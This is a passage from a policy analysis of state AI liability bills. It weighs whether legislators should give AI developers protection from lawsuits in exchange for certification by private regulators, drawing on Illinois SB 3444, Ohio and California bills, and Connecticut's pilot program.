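The PIP rulings worried other European certifiers, according to Informa Pharma Intelligence's *New PIP Court Ruling Sends Further Shockwaves Through EU Medtech Sector*. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that private certification could lose its appeal for industry and legislators as courts subject it to the principles that govern public regulation. Neither source shows that certifiers left the market because of the lawsuits. A 2017 EU regulation increased certifiers' duties, requiring them to make a surprise inspection at least once every five years, take samples, and check that a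 manufacturer's raw materials match its output.

Legislators who fear that private regulators will quit could offer them limited protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbor for good-faith auditors who follow established best practices, provided it does not create a gap in liability. But if the developer is already shielded from liability, protecting the private regulator too is hard to do without creating such a gap.

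### What lawsuits bring to light

During discovery, a stage of litigation, each side must hand over relevant internal documents. This is how the injured homeowner's lawyer got the records of the skipped test. Under SB 813's original text, the home-repair company could have asked a judge to end the case because of its certificate, perhaps before the lawyer had seen those records. Under Ohio's presumption, discovery would continue, since the homeowner would need it to prove a broken promise. But lawyers who are paid only when they win would probably take fewer cases that require clear and convincing evidence, so discovery would happen less often.

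Some of what lawyers find reaches the public. In August 2026, after an $88 million verdict over a hernia mesh made by Covidien, the law firm Levin Papantonio offered journalists trial exhibits that had been under seal (*$88 Million Verdict in First Federal Covidien Hernia Mesh Bellwether Trial* (2026)). The firm benefits from the publicity, but other patients and manufacturers may also learn from the documents. This source of information is slow and unreliable, because the exhibits were secret until the trial and most cases settle without one.

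A private regulator could see a developer's test records earlier, including at companies that have never hurt anyone, and could warn one developer about a danger it had found at another. The public would learn much less, because private regulators in Ohio and Minnesota would report mostly combined or anonymous results and could redact trade secrets. Minnesota's bill would require them to keep all their records on each assessment for ten years, but this is useful only if someone later has the right to see them.

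Lawsuits also help show whether private regulators are any good. The Gujarat researchers knew that auditors were lying only because someone measured the pollution again. A suit against a certified developer is a crude second measurement. It happens only after an injury, so it is a poor guide to the average certificate, but it shows where a private regulator missed something. If a certificate were conclusive proof of due care, states would lose that check while they were trying to learn which private regulators to trust. States that want to offer this protection could replace some of the lost information by investigating serious accidents themselves and publishing what they find.

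### Mistakes by juries

Supporters of the exchange can answer that juries make mistakes too, because hindsight can make a reasonable decision look careless. A private regulator has more expertise and judges the developer before the outcome is known. Courts also make mistakes that favor defendants, and some patients with good malpractice claims get nothing.

There is no reliable error rate for juries in AI cases, but suppose they reach the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whether or not the developer was careful. In the example of the 1,000 developers, juries would make about 4 mistakes in the 19 lawsuits, while treating the certificate as conclusive would lead to 10. Conclusive certificates would lead to fewer mistakes than juries only if more than about 97.6% of certified developers were careful.

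The threshold is lower if carelessness has less effect on accidents. If careless developers injured people only twice as often as careful ones, instead of ten times as often, certificates would need to be correct about 89% of the time. Private regulators might achieve that, but carelessness also matters less when it adds little to the risk.

Under the ordinary rule, jurors can hear about both the certificate and the skipped test, so a good certificate should reduce their mistakes, particularly if the private regulator can explain why it thought a precaution was unnecessary.

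The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. A careful developer that loses a lawsuit pays damages it shouldn't owe, but it can appeal. When a certificate wrongly protects a careless developer, the injured person bears the loss, and the state bills describe no way for that person to challenge the certificate itself. A weak standard also repeats the same mistake for every developer that relies on it. A jury verdict normally affects only one case, although Ball is right that a very large one could frighten a whole industry.

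Legislators could reduce both risks by giving more weight to certificates based on more thorough examinations. An audit that relies on the developer's own account could count as ordinary evidence. Legislators could withhold a presumption of due care until private regulators can detect serious deception, and then apply it only to the version of the model that the regulators examined.

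## Whether developers would accept oversight without protection

Suppose 30 developers would apply for certification for business reasons alone, and another 20 would apply only if a certificate protected them from lawsuits. Offering protection brings those 20 under oversight, but people injured by any of the 50 lose some of their legal claims. If 45 of the 50 would have applied anyway, the legislature weakens claims against all 50 to bring in 5. It can't easily limit the offer to developers that need it, because any developer can say it would otherwise stay out.

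No state has run such a system long enough to count how many developers join. For now, the evidence consists of companies' statements about bills and the outside testing they already accept.

### OpenAI and the Illinois shield

In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited lawsuits over catastrophes caused by advanced AI, as Tolomia reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a human did it. The warehouse owner and the homeowner in the earlier examples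 would have kept their claims.

A developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would have escaped liability if it had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a summary of its test results at release. It would have been allowed to redact both documents to protect trade secrets.

SB 3444 did not require anyone outside the company to judge whether the protocol was good enough. Suppose a developer's protocol is to ask each new model ten questions about making viruses. The developer asks them, publishes a summary and releases the model, which then helps a terrorist group start an epidemic. The victims' families might prove that any competent tester would have asked hundreds of questions, but that is evidence of carelessness, and the shield would defeat a claim based on it. Under Ohio's HB 628, a private regulator would have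 had to certify the model for that risk first, and could have insisted on more questions.

The two bills also treat broken promises differently. SB 3444 required the developer's protocol to describe how it would monitor a deployed model, but the liability protection depended only on following the protocol "prior to the release". A developer that stopped monitoring a month after release would apparently have kept its protection unless its conduct was reckless. Under the Ohio bill, the families could overcome the presumption by proving that the developer had broken a promise to the private regulator and that this led to the epidemic.

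Economic theory partly supports SB 3444's choice of harms, because the threat of lawsuits deters a company least when the damage exceeds what it owns. But the theory supports protection for those harms only in exchange for oversight, and SB 3444 required little that developers weren't already doing. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by letting a federal agency test its models, on certain terms. Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft had signed testing agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation by May 2026, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Complying with another state's "substantially similar" safety law would also have been enough, so a company already obeying California's SB 53 might have received the protection without doing anything new.

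According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

About a month after OpenAI endorsed the bill, the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, which Transformer obtained, that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had said nothing about the safe harbor, and some people took its silence for approval. Niedermeyer's explanation is hard to reconcile with the sponsor's description of the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", since protection from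 liability was most of what the bill offered.

The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, a successor to SB 3261 that requires yearly outside audits without offering liability protection in return. Governor Pritzker has since signed SB 315, according to the Daily Herald.

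It is hard to tell from OpenAI's reversal what the company wants. Transformer suggested that it might have come to appreciate the stakes, or that its head of public affairs might have been "reading the room". A company can want protection from lawsuits and still decide that asking for it in public would do more harm than good. But two of the largest developers did accept compulsory audits without getting immunity in return, which weakens the claim that companies like them won't tolerate oversight without it.

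### Supporting a law and submitting to it

OpenAI and Anthropic also backed the final version of California's SB 813, under which an audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. At first sight, this is better evidence that developers would accept oversight without protection than their support for the Illinois law, because SB 813 sets up the kind of voluntary system that developers supposedly won't join without a legal reward.

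Supporters of the exchange can fairly reply that endorsing a voluntary law doesn't commit a company to anything. OpenAI could praise SB 813 and never hire a private regulator. Its support for the Illinois audits committed it to more, since it must now undergo them, but that mandate also binds its competitors. A company may accept an expensive audit if its rivals must pay for one too, yet refuse to be the only one paying. Neither endorsement shows that a developer would volunteer for oversight.

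After SB 813 lost its liability clause, TechNet complained that the bill lacked clear incentives. This suggests that some companies wanted more than a certificate in exchange for oversight, although the trade group was arguing against the bill and had reason to find fault with it.

Developers' actions are more informative than their endorsements. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and found it significantly more capable at cyberattack tasks, according to Transformer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had measured the length of software tasks an early version could complete. Together with the federal testing agreements, these cases show that several leading developers let outsiders examine their most capable models without being offered protection from injury suits in return.

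Such testing is still much less demanding than certification. The testers measured what a model could do, and Anthropic didn't need to pass their tests. A private regulator could refuse a certificate, order changes, and later publicly withdraw its approval. Brundage and colleagues found that developers that grant deeper access can often influence what evaluators examine and publish. A company that welcomes testers on those terms might well refuse an examiner it couldn't influence.

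In its essay *What makes a country ready to govern AI?*, Fathom notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each "pointed toward" outside evaluation of advanced models. That is probably accurate, but it weakens Fathom's original case for a legal reward. If the companies want outside evaluation, a legislature has less reason to offer them liability protection for accepting it.

### Rewards that leave lawsuits alone

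A certificate can be worth money even if it has no effect in court. Government agencies could prefer certified products, customers could trust them more, and insurers could charge their makers less. Fathom's February 2026 workshop in Paris, described in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, included a panel on market incentives for outside testing.

In the earlier example of the code-writing model, such a reward would have to exceed $300,000. The certified package cost the small developer $1.5 million, which was $300,000 more than it saved in expected damages. If certification also brought in $400,000 of extra profit from a state contract, the developer would buy the package. Safety would improve as much as under full protection, and the warehouse owners would keep their claims.

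Even full protection didn't attract the developer with only $10 million in assets, because the package cost it $900,000 more than it saved. A contract worth $1 million in extra profit would more than cover that loss, so the developer would accept. The poorest developers have little to fear from lawsuits, so protection is worth little to them, but they benefit from extra sales as much as other developers do.

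#### Government contracts and customers' trust

Procurement is the easiest of these rewards for a legislature to create. The legislature can tell state agencies to buy only certified products or to favor them in close decisions, much as staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in 2025. The state can also ask for precautions that protect third parties, which a private customer might not pay for.

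A procurement preference influences only companies that want to sell to the government. A school district might buy a tutoring app, but no agency is likely to buy a companion chatbot for teenagers. The preference could also become a formality if agencies accepted any certificate, even one for the wrong risk. A district buying a tutoring app needs to know how the app responds to a suicidal student, which a cybersecurity certificate wouldn't cover.

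Customers' trust gives developers the most reason to seek certification when the customers themselves are at risk. A homeowner might pay a little more for a certified repair app, and a hardware chain might insist on one to protect its name. This incentive does less to protect strangers such as the warehouse owner. Ball's supporters can therefore argue that liability protection is most needed for misuse, where the commercial incentive is weakest, but strangers' claims are the ones Weil most wants to keep.

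#### Insurance

Cheaper insurance could be worth more than either. In the example, a fair premium for $100 million of coverage fell from $10 million to $4 million once the developer bought the package. An insurer that couldn't inspect the model might rely on a certificate instead, and even a third of that $6 million discount would pay for the package.

A small developer with only $20 million to lose has little reason to buy $100 million of liability coverage, so someone would have to require it. A bank that builds on the developer's model could do so in its contract, or a legislature could do so by law, as Weil proposes.

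Insurance discounts also work poorly alongside liability protection, because insurers reward precautions only if courts can make the developer pay. Procurement preferences don't have this problem, since an agency can favor certified products under any liability rule.

All the dollar figures here are invented, and nobody has measured what an AI certificate is worth to buyers or insurers. If those benefits are tiny, liability protection may be the only reward large enough to attract developers. Legislators could test this by trying commercial rewards alone before offering protection.

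### Smaller developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are poor guides to what most developers would do. Anthropic was reportedly about to raise $30 billion in May 2026, so a $1.5 million certification bill would be negligible for it. It also has safety staff who can answer an examiner's questions. Both companies face constant attention from legislators and the press. A startup with 15 employees might have to stop work on its product for weeks to prepare for an audit.

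A startup may gain more from a certificate than a large company would. Hospital administrators have heard of Google, but an unknown company has to persuade each buyer that its diagnostic chatbot is safe, and certification could replace dozens of separate reviews. Smaller developers might therefore be more willing than large ones to volunteer for commercial reasons, if they can afford the examination.

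The law may soon make the question moot for the largest companies. Illinois now requires them to hire auditors, and a state can't use protection to induce companies to accept an audit that the law already requires. It could still offer protection in exchange for a broader audit, because the Illinois audits cover only catastrophic risks. The case for offering protection is therefore now strongest for smaller developers and everyday injuries. Companies can usually pay for those injuries, and theory suggests that liability works well when they can.

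### Virginia's study and Connecticut's pilot

Virginia and Connecticut both took up the idea of private regulators in 2026 without offering developers protection from lawsuits.

Virginia's SB 384 originally proposed licensing private regulators through the state's information technology agency, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). Legislators reduced it to a study and passed it 84–14 and 40–0, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April, according to a Fathom press release (2026). The law requires the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for such regulators is feasible.

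The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) lists six things that the commission must consider:

- the risks from AI used in the state
- whether anyone can measure those risks
- existing standards for reducing them
- current ways of checking whether precautions work
- how other states assess AI systems
- the cost to the state

If the commission favors a framework, it must also consider whether a licensing system is feasible and which agency could run it. It doesn't have to consider liability or what would persuade developers to join. The commission could raise both when it looks at other states, but the law requires it to study only how those states assess AI, not how they reward companies for being assessed.

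The report was due on November 1, 2026, three days before the commission's last scheduled meeting of the year (JCOTS). The commission does not appear to have published its findings. Legislators may act anyway, since Cliff Hayes, who sponsored the study in the House of Delegates, expects Virginia to regulate AI in 2027 (Kutner 2026, *Delegate*). He said this in October, when a different body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, made its own recommendations on AI.

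Connecticut went further and created a pilot program as part of a consumer protection law. The governor signed it on June 2, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five private regulators. Each applicant must name the harms it wants to prevent, define an acceptable level of each risk, and propose measurable targets. The program runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026).

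The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets a court admit evidence of verification only in private suits over personal injury or property damage, and only if the suit concerns a risk that the private regulator was approved to check. Developers can't use this evidence when the state sues to enforce the law. Even in private suits, the act creates no defense or presumption for developers.

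The act's clause on using certificates as evidence might leave a verified developer slightly worse off in some lawsuits than it would be in a state with no such law. Courts could probably have admitted a relevant certificate in an injury suit without the clause. But the act limits the evidence to injury and property claims, so a developer whose model passed a private regulator's examination for privacy harms in the pilot couldn't show the certificate to a jury in a privacy suit.

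Another part of the clause concerns companies that were reckless, misled the private regulator or failed to make a correction it required. The Office of Legislative Research reads the act as barring them from using the evidence. On that reading, if the private regulator had ordered the home-repair company to automate its safety tests and the company hadn't done so, the jury would never hear about the certificate. But the clause is worded so that the whole evidence rule doesn't apply to such companies. Read literally, this would also lift the ban on using a certificate against the state. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant to give reckless companies that advantage, so a court would probably follow the office's analysis. A judge might also have to decide whether the company was reckless before the jury could hear the evidence, even when recklessness is one of the questions at trial.

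### What participation figures would show

Connecticut's pilot could become the first real test of whether developers will volunteer for oversight when certification gives them almost no protection in court. The department must evaluate the program by the end of 2028, and a policy institute at the University of Connecticut must report to legislators by January 31, 2029. The institute may consider how much of the industry took part, but the act doesn't require it to. The evaluation will cover at most 15 months, and less in practice, because the department must approve private regulators before any developer can hire one.

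High participation would be strong evidence against the need for protection only if the examinations were demanding. If 40 developers joined and all of them passed without changing anything, their participation would show only that companies like free publicity. The department should therefore record how many applicants failed, how many withdrew before a decision, and what the rest had to fix. It would also help to know which tests applicants were already paying for.

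Low participation would be harder to interpret. Only about 1% of Americans live in Connecticut, so a developer might skip the pilot but still want a certificate that California buyers recognized. It might also object to the cost or to showing its test records to an outsider, and liability protection might not change its mind. Asking companies why they stayed out would help, but they would have an incentive to say they wanted protection.

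The number of developers certified in a state that offered protection would not show how many would have sought certification without it. Similarly, DHS has approved more than 1,000 products and services under the SAFETY Act, which shows that companies will apply for liability protection, but not how many would have accepted the same review without it. Comparing states would also be difficult. If Ohio enacted its presumption, a national developer might get certified there and use the same certificate in Connecticut, which would raise participation in both states. Connecticut's evaluators must also recommend ways for states to recognize each other's systems, and such recognition would make the states even harder to compare.

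A cleaner test would change the reward for certification within one state. Connecticut's pilot will have about two years left after the 2029 report. Legislators could first give certified products a preference in state contracts and see whether more developers applied. If few did, they could add a presumption for only one kind of risk, such as bad medical advice. A jump in applications for that risk alone would be good evidence that protection attracts developers. The presumption would weaken some injured patients' claims, so it should expire unless legislators renew it. Michigan's drug immunity had no expiry date, and repealing it took more than 25 years.
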